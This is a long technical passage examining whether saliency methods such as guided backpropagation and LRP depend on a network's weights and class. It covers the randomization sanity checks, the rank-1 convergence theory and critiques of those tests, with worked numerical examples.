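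The result for Guided Grad-CAM is hard to reconcile with the one for Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heat map by the guided backpropagation image, so it should change wherever the heat map does. For example, if the heat map at two pixels changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while guided backpropagation stays at (3, 2), the product changes from (3, 0) to (0, 2). A reviewer of the submitted manuscript noticed that its Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures next to them. The Guided Grad-CAM pictures were nonzero even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, which is impossible if the two are multiplied. The code may have contained an error, so the finding deserves less confidence than the one for guided backpropagation.

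### Correcting the claim about guided backpropagation

The same reviewer asked whether guided backpropagation had been implemented correctly, because the manuscript described setting activations to zero, whereas the method zeroes backward signals. The published conference paper by Adebayo and colleagues describes this step correctly. It also states that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "show no change regardless of model degradation".

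That wording was too strong. Adebayo and colleagues revised the guided backpropagation experiments in November 2020, and an erratum in their code repository narrows the claim. The method is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts the image.

The corrected claim fits how the method works. The picture is a sum of first-layer filters, so replacing those filters must change it. A network with entirely random weights still gives a recognizable picture, but not necessarily the same one as the trained network.

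The erratum also casts doubt on one of the most striking illustrations in the 2018 paper. Adebayo and colleagues had trained Inception v4, a relative of Inception v3, to estimate children's ages from X-ray images of their bones. They made one guided backpropagation picture with the trained network and another after replacing all its weights, and found the two nearly indistinguishable. Because the replaced weights included those in the lowest layers, one would now expect at least some distortion.

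The higher layers matter most to the criticism of guided backpropagation because they turn features into class scores. The erratum does not change the finding about these layers, and Sixt and colleagues confirmed it independently.

### Deconvnet was not among the methods

Adebayo and colleagues did not include deconvnet in the 2018 tests. They mention it only as the method on which guided backpropagation builds, and as one that Nie and colleagues had analysed. Later literature nevertheless often credits the tests with a finding about deconvnet as well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, describes the failure of "guided backpropagation and deconvolution" as the tests' most discussed result.

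Sixt and colleagues later ran the cascading test on deconvnet, using 200 images per network, and found that it is also insensitive to the weights of later layers. They note that the 2018 paper had reported this failure only for guided backpropagation. Adebayo's follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), then included deconvnet and found both it and guided backpropagation insensitive to the higher-layer weights of VGG-16.

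Deconvnet fails the test in the higher layers, but its results may not match those of guided backpropagation in every layer, because deconvnet does not use the ReLU masks.

### Results with shuffled labels

Guided backpropagation did somewhat better when Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. The image changed visibly, but it still highlighted plausible parts of the input. For a handwritten 0, the image from that network had positive values across most of the digit, much as a viewer might expect from a network that had learned to recognize digits.

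The gradient map and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, changed substantially. The Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input changed mainly in sign but kept the shape of the digit or garment, so an analyst could easily mistake a picture from the memorizing network for a legitimate explanation.

According to the paper's abstract, some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", and the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* repeats this for guided backpropagation. The claim of independence from the data is stronger than the results support. Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where the guided backpropagation picture changed.

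It is unclear how much of that change the labels cause. Networks trained from different random starting weights learn different filters even when the labels are the same, and different first-layer filters alone would alter the image. Separating the two causes would also require comparing networks trained on the correct labels from different starting weights.

### Why a single random filter draws edges

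Adebayo and colleagues also studied a very small network to find out why pictures from random weights show edges. It applies one 3 by 3 filter at every position of a greyscale image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up. If w*x denotes the filter's output across the image x, the network's output is

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max((w*x)ᵢⱼ, 0)

The filter covers each pixel away from the border at nine positions, with a different weight on the pixel each time. The derivative at that pixel is the sum of the weights from the positions where the ReLU was on, so the image affects it only by determining which of the nine ReLUs were on.

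In an evenly lit area, the filter's output is the same everywhere: the brightness times the sum of its weights. The ReLUs there are either all on or all off, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, some ReLUs are on and others are off, so the derivative varies.

A row of ten pixels shows this with a filter of three weights, (2, −3, 2). Let the first five pixels have the value 1 and the last five the value 4. The filter fits at eight positions, where its outputs are

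1, 1, 1, 7, −2, 4, 4, 4

Only the ReLU with −2 is off. The derivatives for the third to the eighth pixel, which the filter covers in all three possible ways, are

1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1

The right half of the row is four times as bright as the left, but the derivative is 1 in both uniform areas, and only the boundary stands out. If we reverse all the signs in the filter, its outputs change sign too, so only the ReLU at the boundary is on. The derivatives become 0, 0, −2, 3, −2, 0, which appear as a bright line with dark borders on an empty background. Both filters highlight the boundary even though neither has learned anything about edges.

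This explains the edges in the small network, but it can't explain why guided backpropagation and the gradient map differ in the randomization test. The small network adds up its neurons with equal positive weights, so the backward signal at every ReLU is +1. The backward ReLU therefore has no negative signals to remove, and the two methods give exactly the same picture. In a real classifier, the backward signals have mixed signs, so the methods give different pictures. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers.

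The reviewers weren't fully convinced either. One called the argument "rather hand wavy". Another objected that a network with one convolutional layer is a combination of edge detection and local pooling, so edges in its explanation aren't necessarily a fault of the method. The second objection holds for the gradient map, which gives the true derivative at every pixel in this example.

### Comparison with an edge detector

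An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness using only the image, so randomizing a network's weights or shuffling its labels can't affect it. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output for three photographs next to images that several methods had produced from a trained Inception v3. By SSIM, the images from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's, and they had also changed least in the weight test.

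"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests the methods on a photograph and an edges-only version of it, made by multiplying the photograph by an edge detector's output. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced similar pictures for both. The paper warns that a viewer who knows the predicted class may see the outline of a bird and take it as the reason the network answered "bird", even when no network was involved.

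The resemblance is a useful warning about judging explanations by eye, but alone it is weak evidence that a method's output does not depend on the network. Image classifiers use edges, so an accurate explanation might also look like an edge drawing, and the small differences between them could come from what the network has learned. One reviewer suggested a more careful comparison that measures how strongly each method's output correlates with the edges, to see whether a network relies on some edges more than others.

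*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors", which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. Nie and colleagues had already seen that guided backpropagation, applied to the trained VGG-16, leaves out parts of the background whose edges an edge detector would mark.

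## How backward rules lose the information in later layers

Guided backpropagation is one of many methods that send a score backward through a network using their own rules. The 2018 tests had found that its pictures hardly depend on the weights of the higher layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, Sixt and colleagues examined eight methods and found the same failure in all of them except DeepLIFT. For several of the methods, they also gave a mathematical reason for the failure, different from the image-recovery theorem of Nie and colleagues.

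### Sharing out a score

The reason is easiest to see in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats a logit as a quantity to divide up. Each neuron receives a share of the logit from above and distributes it among its inputs according to their contributions. An input's contribution is its value times its weight. Suppose a neuron has three inputs that contribute 6, 2 and −3, for a total of 5. The main versions of LRP divide its share as follows:

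| Rule | Shares of the three inputs |
|---|---|
| All contributions in proportion (LRP-0) | 1.2, 0.4, −0.6 |
| Positive contributions only (z⁺) | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Positive ones doubled, negative ones subtracted (α = 2, β = 1) | 1.5, 0.5, −1 |

The shares add up to 1 in each row. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient-times-input in networks of ReLUs and max pooling. The z⁺ rule is the core of deep Taylor decomposition and is equivalent to Excitation Backprop in ReLU networks.

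For a whole layer, the shares form a matrix A, and the signal r becomes A·r in the layer below. Under the z⁺ rule, A has no negative entries.

### The shrinking cone

If we number the matrices from the image upward, the picture is

A₁ · A₂ · … · Aₙ · r

where r is the signal at the top. Each column of A₁ is a list of non-negative numbers, which we can draw as an arrow. Together, the arrows span a cone. The columns of A₁A₂ are sums of the columns of A₁ with non-negative multipliers, so they lie inside that cone, and the columns of A₁A₂A₃ lie inside the cone of A₁A₂. As we include more layers, the cone normally gets narrower, until all the columns point in nearly the same direction.

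A matrix whose columns all have the same direction has rank 1. For example, a matrix with columns (2, 1) and (4, 2) turns the signal (1, 0) into (2, 1) and the signal (0, 1) into (4, 2). These outputs differ only in length, so the two pictures would be identical after rescaling for display.

To see how quickly this happens, take the matrix A with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2) and use it in every layer. (Dividing it by 3 would make each column add up to 1, as under the z⁺ rule, without changing any direction.)

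| Product | Columns | Angle between them | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 36.9° | 0.80 |
| A² | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 12.7° | 0.976 |
| A³ | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 4.2° | 0.997 |
| A⁴ | (41, 40) and (40, 41) | 1.4° | 0.9997 |

The signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) start 90° apart and end 1.4° apart. If they came from the logits for "dog" and "teapot", the two images would look the same.

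The example also shows why the later layers lose their influence. Suppose we start from (1, 0) and replace one of the four matrices with one whose columns are (1, 3) and (2, 1). Replacing the top matrix changes the result from (41, 40) to (53, 55), a turn of 1.8°. Replacing the bottom matrix changes it to (40, 55), a turn of 9.7°. The top layer can only select a direction within the narrow cone that the lower layers produce, while the bottom layer moves the cone itself. A weight-randomization test that starts at the top therefore randomizes many layers before the picture changes much.

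A little information about the top signal survives. The difference between (41, 40) and (40, 41) is (1, −1), which is what we get by sending the difference between the two starting signals through A⁴. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the common part and makes this difference visible. Contrastive versions of LRP and Excitation Backprop use such a subtraction. This probably explains why, when Gupta and Arora randomized VGG-16 block by block from the top, the LRP map still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks, while the contrastive LRP map lost much of it.

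### The conditions of the theorem

Sixt and colleagues state the result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices, which can all be different. If the product of the sequence converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, that limit has rank 1.

The theorem's exclusion of right angles matters for convolutional layers. Two neurons at opposite ends of a feature map may have receptive fields that don't overlap. Their pictures then share no pixels, and their columns remain at right angles however many layers the signal passes through. But logits depend on the whole image, so the theorem applies better to class-insensitivity than to comparisons between neurons at different places.

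These conditions are not quite enough. Let the n-th matrix have the columns (1, 0) and (1/2ⁿ, 1). The product of the first n matrices has the columns (1, 0) and (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ, 1), which approach (1, 0) and (1, 1). Neither column is zero and they aren't at right angles, but they stay at least 45° apart, so the limit has rank 2. The cone doesn't narrow to a single direction because the later matrices mix the signal less and less. It does if every entry is positive and, within each matrix, the largest entry is at most some fixed multiple of the smallest, because each layer then narrows the cone by at least a fixed proportion.

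Real networks have a limited number of layers and many zero entries, so even the corrected theorem is only a guide to what to expect. We have to measure how close a particular network comes to rank 1.

Gibaru and Nyiri explain the convergence another way. They show that under a non-negative rule, relevance moves from the logit to the pixels like a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. If a neuron's two inputs have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the walk moves to the first input three times out of four. After enough well-mixed steps, the walk's position barely depends on its starting point, which here is the class logit.

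### Why a backward ReLU is a different case

This theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or deconvnet, as Sixt and colleagues acknowledge. Applying a ReLU to the signal makes the backward pass nonlinear, and they call the result a different failure. For guided backpropagation, they cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the weights as an empirical finding, not a theorem.

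The backward ReLU makes the signal non-negative, but the weights can still have negative entries. Suppose every layer has the transposed weight matrix Wᵀ with columns (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and all the neurons are on. Multiplying the signal (1, 0) by Wᵀ gives (3, −1). The backward ReLU cuts this to (3, 0), and the next layer's weights turn it into (9, −3). In the same way, the signal (0, 1) becomes (−1, 3) and then (−3, 9). The two signals are 127° apart after the multiplication at every layer, so a backward ReLU alone doesn't guarantee that signals align.

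In wide layers with many random weights, however, they do. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Sixt and colleagues, treats the weights as independent of the signals. If two signals have the cosine ρ before a backward ReLU, then after the ReLU and the random weights their cosine is approximately

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ · (π − arccos ρ)) / π

The cosine between two unrelated signals starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. Two lists of random positive and negative numbers usually have a dot product near zero because the terms cancel. The backward ReLU removes the negative numbers, so the remaining terms can only add up. The gradient rule has no backward ReLU, so under the same assumptions the cosine stays at 0.

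So a backward ReLU can erase the starting signal in a typical random layer, even though it doesn't with some matrices. It erases the signal more slowly than in the example with non-negative matrices, where the cosine was already 0.976 after two layers.

### Three tests on 200 images

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained the small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images in ten classes. They used 200 images for each network.

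One test used structural similarity to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit. For the failing methods, the two maps were almost identical, with scores very close to 1. The other methods scored between about 0.4 and 0.8. Cascading randomization of the weights divided the methods into the same two groups.

For the third test they introduced a new measure, cosine similarity convergence. They picked a layer and replaced the signal that had arrived there with a list of Gaussian random numbers. They sent this list down to the image, did the same with a second random list, and computed the cosine between the two signals at every layer on the way. A cosine near 1 means that the lower layers have erased whatever distinguished the two lists. This resembles the random mixture of neurons that Mahendran and Vedaldi used in 2016, but it replaces a judgement by eye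 with a number for each layer.

This test isolates the backward pass better than weight randomization does, because the photograph, the weights and the forward-pass record all stay the same. It is limited in convolutional layers, where Sixt and colleagues computed one cosine per location, across all channels, and reported the median. Suppose the signals at two locations are (3, 6) and (1, 2) in one pass, and (1, 2) and (3, 6) in the other. The cosine is 1 at both locations, even though the two passes emphasize different ones. A median near 1 therefore does not show whether the distribution of the signal across the image still depends on the class. The cosines at the pixels also mean little, because two signals with only three colour channels can easily point in similar directions.

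The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP-0, which is the same as gradient-times-input. Several methods exceeded 0.99 even in the six-layer network. One version of LRP that weights negative contributions heavily (α = 5, β = 4) converged less strongly on VGG-16.

| Method | Does the theorem apply directly? | Sensitive to later layers in the tests? |
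|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with z⁺, Excitation Backprop | yes | no |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1; PatternAttribution | no, some entries are negative | no |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvnet, RectGrad | no, the backward pass is not linear | no |
| LRP-0, DeepLIFT | no | yes |

(PatternAttribution weights the signal by patterns estimated from training data. RectGrad is a relative of guided backpropagation that discards all but the strongest signals.)

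The second and third rows matter most for judging the theory. Most of these methods fail without meeting the theorem's conditions, so non-negative matrices are one of several causes of the failure. The failing methods all meet a weaker condition, in that they reduce or remove the negative terms that would otherwise cancel part of the signal.

For guided backpropagation, the random-weight calculation gives a cosine of only 0.91 after thirteen layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG-16. The measured value is higher. In a trained network the masks and weights depend on each other, and this seems to align the signals further.

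### Why DeepLIFT passes

DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the photograph with its response to a reference image, such as a black or blurred one. It replaces the derivative with a multiplier, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines as an input's contribution to the change in the output, divided by the change in that input. If the input of a ReLU rises from −1 for the reference to 3 for the photograph, the output rises from 0 to 3. The multiplier is then 3/4, while the derivative at 3 is 1.

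DeepLIFT avoids the z⁺ rule's problem because of how it handles signs, not because of its multiplier. Although it tracks positive and negative contributions separately, it lets them change places at negative weights. If an input with a negative weight falls, the output rises, so a negative change below becomes a positive one above. Sixt and colleagues identified this exchange as the reason the method doesn't converge.

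To check, they removed the exchange, so that positive contributions passed only through positive weights and negative contributions only through negative ones. The backward pass then splits into two separate chains. The positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices. In the negative chain, multiplying two non-positive matrices gives a non-negative one, so the theorem applies there too. The altered DeepLIFT converged, as the theory predicted. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, since a single change to one method produced the failure.

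### Class-insensitive maps that score well

Gibaru and Nyiri repeated the comparison between classes on VGG-16 with 50 photographs. For each photograph, they made maps for the two highest-ranked classes and computed the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values. The correlation rounded to 1.00 for five of the six rules they tested and was 0.76 for the sixth, LRP-0. One of the five rules uses α = 2 and β = 1, which confirms that negative entries alone do not preserve information about the class.

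The two highest-ranked classes are often related, so a method can fail this comparison more easily than one that uses a random logit. Taking absolute values also raises the figure for LRP-0, because both of its maps are multiplied by the same photograph. The gap between 1.00 and 0.76 may therefore understate how much LRP-0 depends on the class.

Gibaru and Nyiri say the images depend little on the class because the class enters only through the output layer. That can't be the whole reason, because the same is true of gradient-times-input, which does vary with the class. The layers below must also erase the difference between classes, and the shrinking cone describes this step for the non-negative rules.

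They also measured how well the maps predict which parts of a photograph the network needs. They blurred 16-by-16-pixel patches, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse order, and subtracted the areas under the two curves. Higher scores are better, and a random map scores about 0. The z⁺ rule scored 0.431 and LRP-0 only 0.053. In photographs of cats and dogs, 82% of the z⁺ relevance lay on the animal, compared with 74% for LRP-0 and 58% for a random map.

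So the map that ranks the pixels identically for two classes does much better on this test than the map that distinguishes the classes. Gibaru and Nyiri note that maps that cover the object score well. For a photograph with a single object, a method can cover the object without any information about the class, so a high deletion score is poor evidence that the map explains why the network chose one class over another.

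### Alignment with the input

Of the two earlier theories, Sixt and colleagues prove convergence only for rules with non-negative matrices, and Nie and colleagues explain guided backpropagation's copying only under Gaussian weights. In a 2025 preprint, Zheng and colleagues propose that a single mechanism, which they call input alignment, underlies guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. In their account, each method combines the weights of activated neurons, and the combination points towards the layer's input. They attribute this to negative filtering, the removal of negative values during the backward pass.

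Guided backpropagation fits this account without any non-negative matrix. At a layer with input h, its result is

r′ = Σᵢ cᵢ · wᵢ, over the neurons that were on

where wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i and cᵢ is its signal after the backward ReLU, so cᵢ is zero or positive. The entries of wᵢ may have any sign. But wᵢ·h is positive for every neuron that was on (ignoring the added constant), so if the weight vectors are isotropic, the sum points along h on average, just as random filters add up to the patch. Two different starting signals end up similar because both results resemble the same h.

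The effect can grow from layer to layer. In the earlier example with the patch (3, 4) and eight evenly spaced filters, adding the four active filters with equal multipliers gave an arrow 14° from the patch. If the signal from above is already aligned with this layer's output, the multipliers are instead the filters' own outputs, 3, 4.95, 4 and 0.71. The sum is then (6, 8), which is twice the patch and so points in the same direction. Once a signal has aligned with the output of one layer, it tends to be well aligned in the next, and both the strengths of the signals and the masks help to align it.

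In the theory of Sixt and colleagues, different signals end in the same direction because the lower matrices force them to converge. Under input alignment, that direction is the image itself or the part of it that the active filters can represent. Input alignment therefore explains both the insensitivity and the crispness, whereas rank-1 convergence alone explains only the insensitivity, because the shared direction need not resemble anything recognizable.

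Zheng and colleagues ran experiments to challenge each of the earlier explanations, and they present the results as support for their own. To test the reliance on Gaussian weights, they drew weights from ring-shaped and uniform distributions instead, and the pictures still aligned with the image.

An experiment challenging Sixt and colleagues' shrinking-cone explanation removed weights instead of randomizing them. The shrinking cone gives no reason to expect different results from these two changes, because neither can take the signal outside the cone of the lower layers. Input alignment does, because random weights still provide many active neurons pointing in many directions, while removing weights leaves fewer active neurons to combine.

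Comparing large and small activations tests whether the copy is fully explained by a point Binder and colleagues stress, that strongly active channels tend to keep their influence when the layers above are random. If it is, weakly active neurons should contribute little to the copy. Under input alignment, they should contribute too, only less. In the eight-filter example, the two active filters with the largest outputs sum to an arrow 1.85 long and the two with the smallest outputs to an arrow 0.77 long, both pointing in the same direction, 14° from the patch. For Gaussian filters in many dimensions, the weaker half of the active filters contributes about a quarter as much of the patch per filter as the stronger half (0.32c against 1.27c), with the same amount of noise. A picture from the weaker half should therefore show the same image, but about four times fainter relative to the noise.

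This explanation is best supported for random layers, which are isotropic by construction. Trained filters favour certain directions, and the dead zones that Nie and colleagues described are directions in which alignment fails. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* suggests a way to study the difference. It gives random weights a single property of the trained ones, such as their singular vectors (the directions to which a layer responds), the strengths of those responses, or the share of neurons that are active. Across the models tested, each property consistently makes the input either easier or harder to recover. Repeating this with guided backpropagation pictures would show which departures from isotropy remove parts of the photograph and whether any of them restore information about the class.

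## Objections to the weight-randomization test

Guided backpropagation pictures barely respond to the weights in a network's later layers. Critics of the weight-randomization test mostly accept this finding and disagree about what follows from it. Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the test:

- A method that fails cannot explain a network's decisions.
- A method that passes is faithful, meaning that its maps show which parts of the image the network relied on.
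- The more a method's maps change, the better the method is.

Adebayo and colleagues argued only that failing the test should disqualify a method. They considered methods that fail inadequate for finding outliers in the data, explaining the relationship a network has learned between inputs and outputs, or debugging the network.

### Images with only one object

An MNIST image contains a digit on a black background and nothing else. If a trained network and a random one both yield a picture of the digit, the reason may be the image and not the method. Yona and Greenfeld make this argument in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the comparison. They propose to average the difference over several tasks t:

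effect(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · [map(x, network trained on t) − map(x, random network)]

For one such task, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. On an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different pictures for this network and for a random one. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit comes from digit recognition with probability 2/3 and from damage detection with probability 1/3, because only half the images in damage detection are intact. So even if the difference between the trained and random networks' pictures is zero for digit recognition and d for damage detection, the average difference is d/3, and guided backpropagation passes the test.

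Two further experiments put several objects in one image. In the first, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the network trained on digits and the added shape for the other, and both images differed from those from a network with random weights.

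The other experiment used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The photographs came from ten classes in two groups of five, and the correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. After fine-tuning on these pairs, a ResNet18 was about 77% accurate, and its guided backpropagation picture for the espresso and baboon showed only the espresso. The pictures from a ResNet18 with random weights and from one without the fine-tuning showed both halves.

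These results show that guided backpropagation depends on learned weights, but they don't show that it depends on the label. Yona and Greenfeld always swapped the whole network and never made images for two classes from the same network. A network that only has to name digits can learn convolutional filters that don't respond to circles, and partial image recovery then leaves the circle out, whichever logit we select. The experiments are therefore consistent with what Nie and colleagues saw in the partly trained VGG-16.

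Different first-layer filters are probably not enough to explain the result. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, and at that scale a piece of a circle looks much like a piece of a digit. The network needs layers with larger receptive fields to remove one and keep the other. But the random network differs from the trained ones in every layer, so we can't tell from the experiments which layers matter.

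The ResNet18 without fine-tuning even provides some evidence of class-insensitivity. Yona and Greenfeld say they made the maps for the true label. If they mean the ordinary "espresso" logit, the picture for "espresso" also showed the baboon. But the gradient map highlighted both halves too, so this example doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

A better test would train one network with two outputs, one naming the digit in an image and the other the shape, on top of shared convolutional layers. If guided backpropagation showed both objects for both outputs, while the gradient map favoured the object each output names, then the guided backpropagation image would depend on the weights but not on which output was being explained. One could also randomize only the layers above the last convolution, which none of the three experiments did.

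The argument about single objects also wrongly assumes that the digit is the right answer for both the random network and the trained one, when an accurate map of a random network is noise. Gradient maps changed in the 2018 tests on the same images, so the choice of task can't fully explain this failure, although it can make a failure look worse than it is.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the gradient map and guided backpropagation both pass the test when the tasks are suitable, so the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Their evidence is a few example pictures, with no numerical measure of similarity.

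### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from a conflict between two kinds of test. Using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the important regions substantially better than the gradient map, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients did. Weight randomization reversed the order and placed guided backpropagation below all three gradient methods.

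One objection is that top-down randomization keeps the lower layers of a network intact while it randomizes the upper ones. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no classifier built on top of them can respond to it, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful method should leave that pixel blank before and after randomization, which makes its two maps similar.

Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomized the layers above it with five different seeds, and made LRP maps. Faces, a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant. A map of the total activity at layer 12, made without any classifier, had much the same pattern.

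They also prove that strong activations tend to stay influential. Consider a neuron in a random layer whose inputs include some strong channels, each at least K times as active as any of the weak ones. Given that the strong channels together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the weak ones contribute at least as much is at most

1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(number of weak channels / number of strong channels)

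For one channel with output 10 and one with output 1, this probability is about 3%. With 100 channels of output 1 and one of output 10, it is 25%. The effect is therefore largest when few channels are active. In the three networks Binder and colleagues measured, the probabilities were mostly low.

However, this theorem fits LRP better than guided backpropagation. It concerns the product of a weight and a neuron's output, which LRP and gradient-times-input both use to assign relevance. Guided backpropagation uses only the weight and a check that the output was above zero. Suppose one channel has output 10 and weight 1, and another has output 1 and weight 2. They contribute 10 and 2 to the next neuron, but guided backpropagation sends them signals in the ratio 1 to 2. Binder and colleagues prove that larger contributions receive at least as much relevance in gradient-times-input, Shapley values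 and a version of LRP, but their proof does not cover guided backpropagation. Strong activations may still affect its pictures indirectly, through the masks.

Skip connections give another reason to expect similar maps after randomization, since a faithful map shouldn't change much if the network's output hardly changes. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. LRP produced separate maps for the bypass and the randomized path. The bypass map hardly changed and the other changed a great deal, but their sum looked almost the same as before.

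This is a good objection to randomizing single layers of a residual network. It doesn't apply to VGG-16, which has no skip connections, or to randomizing the final layer, which no signal can bypass.

The best reply to this line of argument is to compare a method's maps for different classes, which requires no randomization. When Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes, the methods outside the failing group produced moderately similar maps, as Binder and colleagues would predict, since both classes draw on the same features. Guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps, which is much more similarity than that argument predicts.

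The occlusion results don't vindicate guided backpropagation either, because class-insensitive maps can score well on occlusion tests. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also an imperfect criterion, since the altered images are partly implausible and the scores depend on how they are altered.

### Noise does well

The gradient methods have an advantage in the randomization test that has nothing to do with their quality. For two patches A and B with equal means, ignoring small constants, structural similarity is

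2 · cov(A, B) / (var(A) + var(B))

If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, and so is the similarity. Binder and colleagues prove that no method can be expected to score better than such noise unless its two maps are negatively related. They prove the same for rank correlation and for a normalized squared distance.

A method could return the same edge drawing for every network, plus noise that depends on the weights and has three times the variance of the drawing. If the drawing has variance 1, each map has variance 4, and the similarity between two networks' maps is 2 · 1/(4 + 4) = 0.25. The method would appear to react strongly to randomization, although everything recognizable in its maps comes from the image.

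Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are statistically close to noise. In the experiments, the squared distance between the gradient maps before and after randomization was close to 2, the value for unrelated maps with mean zero. The noise is a real property of the derivative and depends on the weights, so the gradient map is sensitive to them. But the large change in the map doesn't show that useful information changed.

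This weakens the case for gradient maps but doesn't strengthen the case for guided backpropagation, whose high similarity has a different cause. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They explicitly accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. In their preprint they called the test "often overestimated", but in the abstract of the version published in 2023 they say only that it "can be overinterpreted".

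### Signs, scale and what a viewer sees

Besides objecting to absolute values, Sundararajan and Taly criticized how researchers display the maps. In their own maps, which showed positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels, parts of a handwritten 8 switched channels as the network became random. The trained network's map followed whole strokes, while the random networks' maps were disjointed.

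Even then, the display had a second problem. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for the baseline, and this total approached zero as Sundararajan and Taly randomized more layers. The usual program hides this drop completely because it stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 255.

Guided backpropagation loses information in the same way, since selecting another class mainly changes the picture's overall brightness. Showing the brightness would let a viewer see that something had changed, but not which parts of the image the network used as evidence.

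*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some measures in the 2018 tests distinguished the maps of trained networks from those of randomized networks even when the maps looked very similar to a viewer. A difference that only a correlation coefficient can detect is of little use to a person looking at the map, but even a faint difference may matter if a program processes the map further, as when Gu and Tresp subtracted one class's map from another's.

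### Two repaired versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified tests. One of them, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. In the example of the fixed edge drawing, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would lower the noise variance from 3 times the drawing's variance to 0.06 times. The similarity would rise from 0.25 to 0.94, making it obvious that the drawing does not depend on the network.

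As described in the 2023 workshop version, Efficient MPRT randomizes all the parameters and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex, instead of measuring similarity. The test is based on the idea that a trained network should produce a more orderly map than a random one. Hedström and colleagues report that both variants are more reliable measurements than the original test.

Efficient MPRT seems poorly suited to testing guided backpropagation, because guided backpropagation fails in the later layers and randomizing all layers at once can't reveal that. Guided backpropagation also produces a detailed copy of the photograph from a random VGG-16, but leaves out much of the background when the network is trained. Randomization may well make the picture more complex, so guided backpropagation could pass only because the copy had become more complete. Smooth MPRT avoids this problem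 if it keeps the layer-by-layer procedure, but its averaging should change guided backpropagation pictures little, since they contain little noise.

### Which conclusions survive

Pure noise passes the test, so passing does not show that a method is faithful. Ranking methods by how much their maps change is also unsound, because noise would rank first.

It is still justified to reject a method that fails the test for some purposes, such as diagnosing a network's mistakes, unless the failure is an artefact of the measure, as with integrated gradients on MNIST. Suppose a network's convolutional layers respond to both an espresso and a baboon, and its final layers wrongly use the baboon as evidence for "espresso". An accurate map for "espresso" would highlight the baboon. Guided backpropagation would highlight both objects, just as it would for a network that correctly used the espresso, so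 it could not reveal the mistake.

The claim that such a method is useless for debugging in general is too strong. Guided backpropagation can reveal when a network's convolutional layers have stopped responding to an object, as the digits and shapes demonstrate. It can help show which parts of an image reach the upper layers, but not how those layers turn them into a class.

### Object detectors and vision transformers

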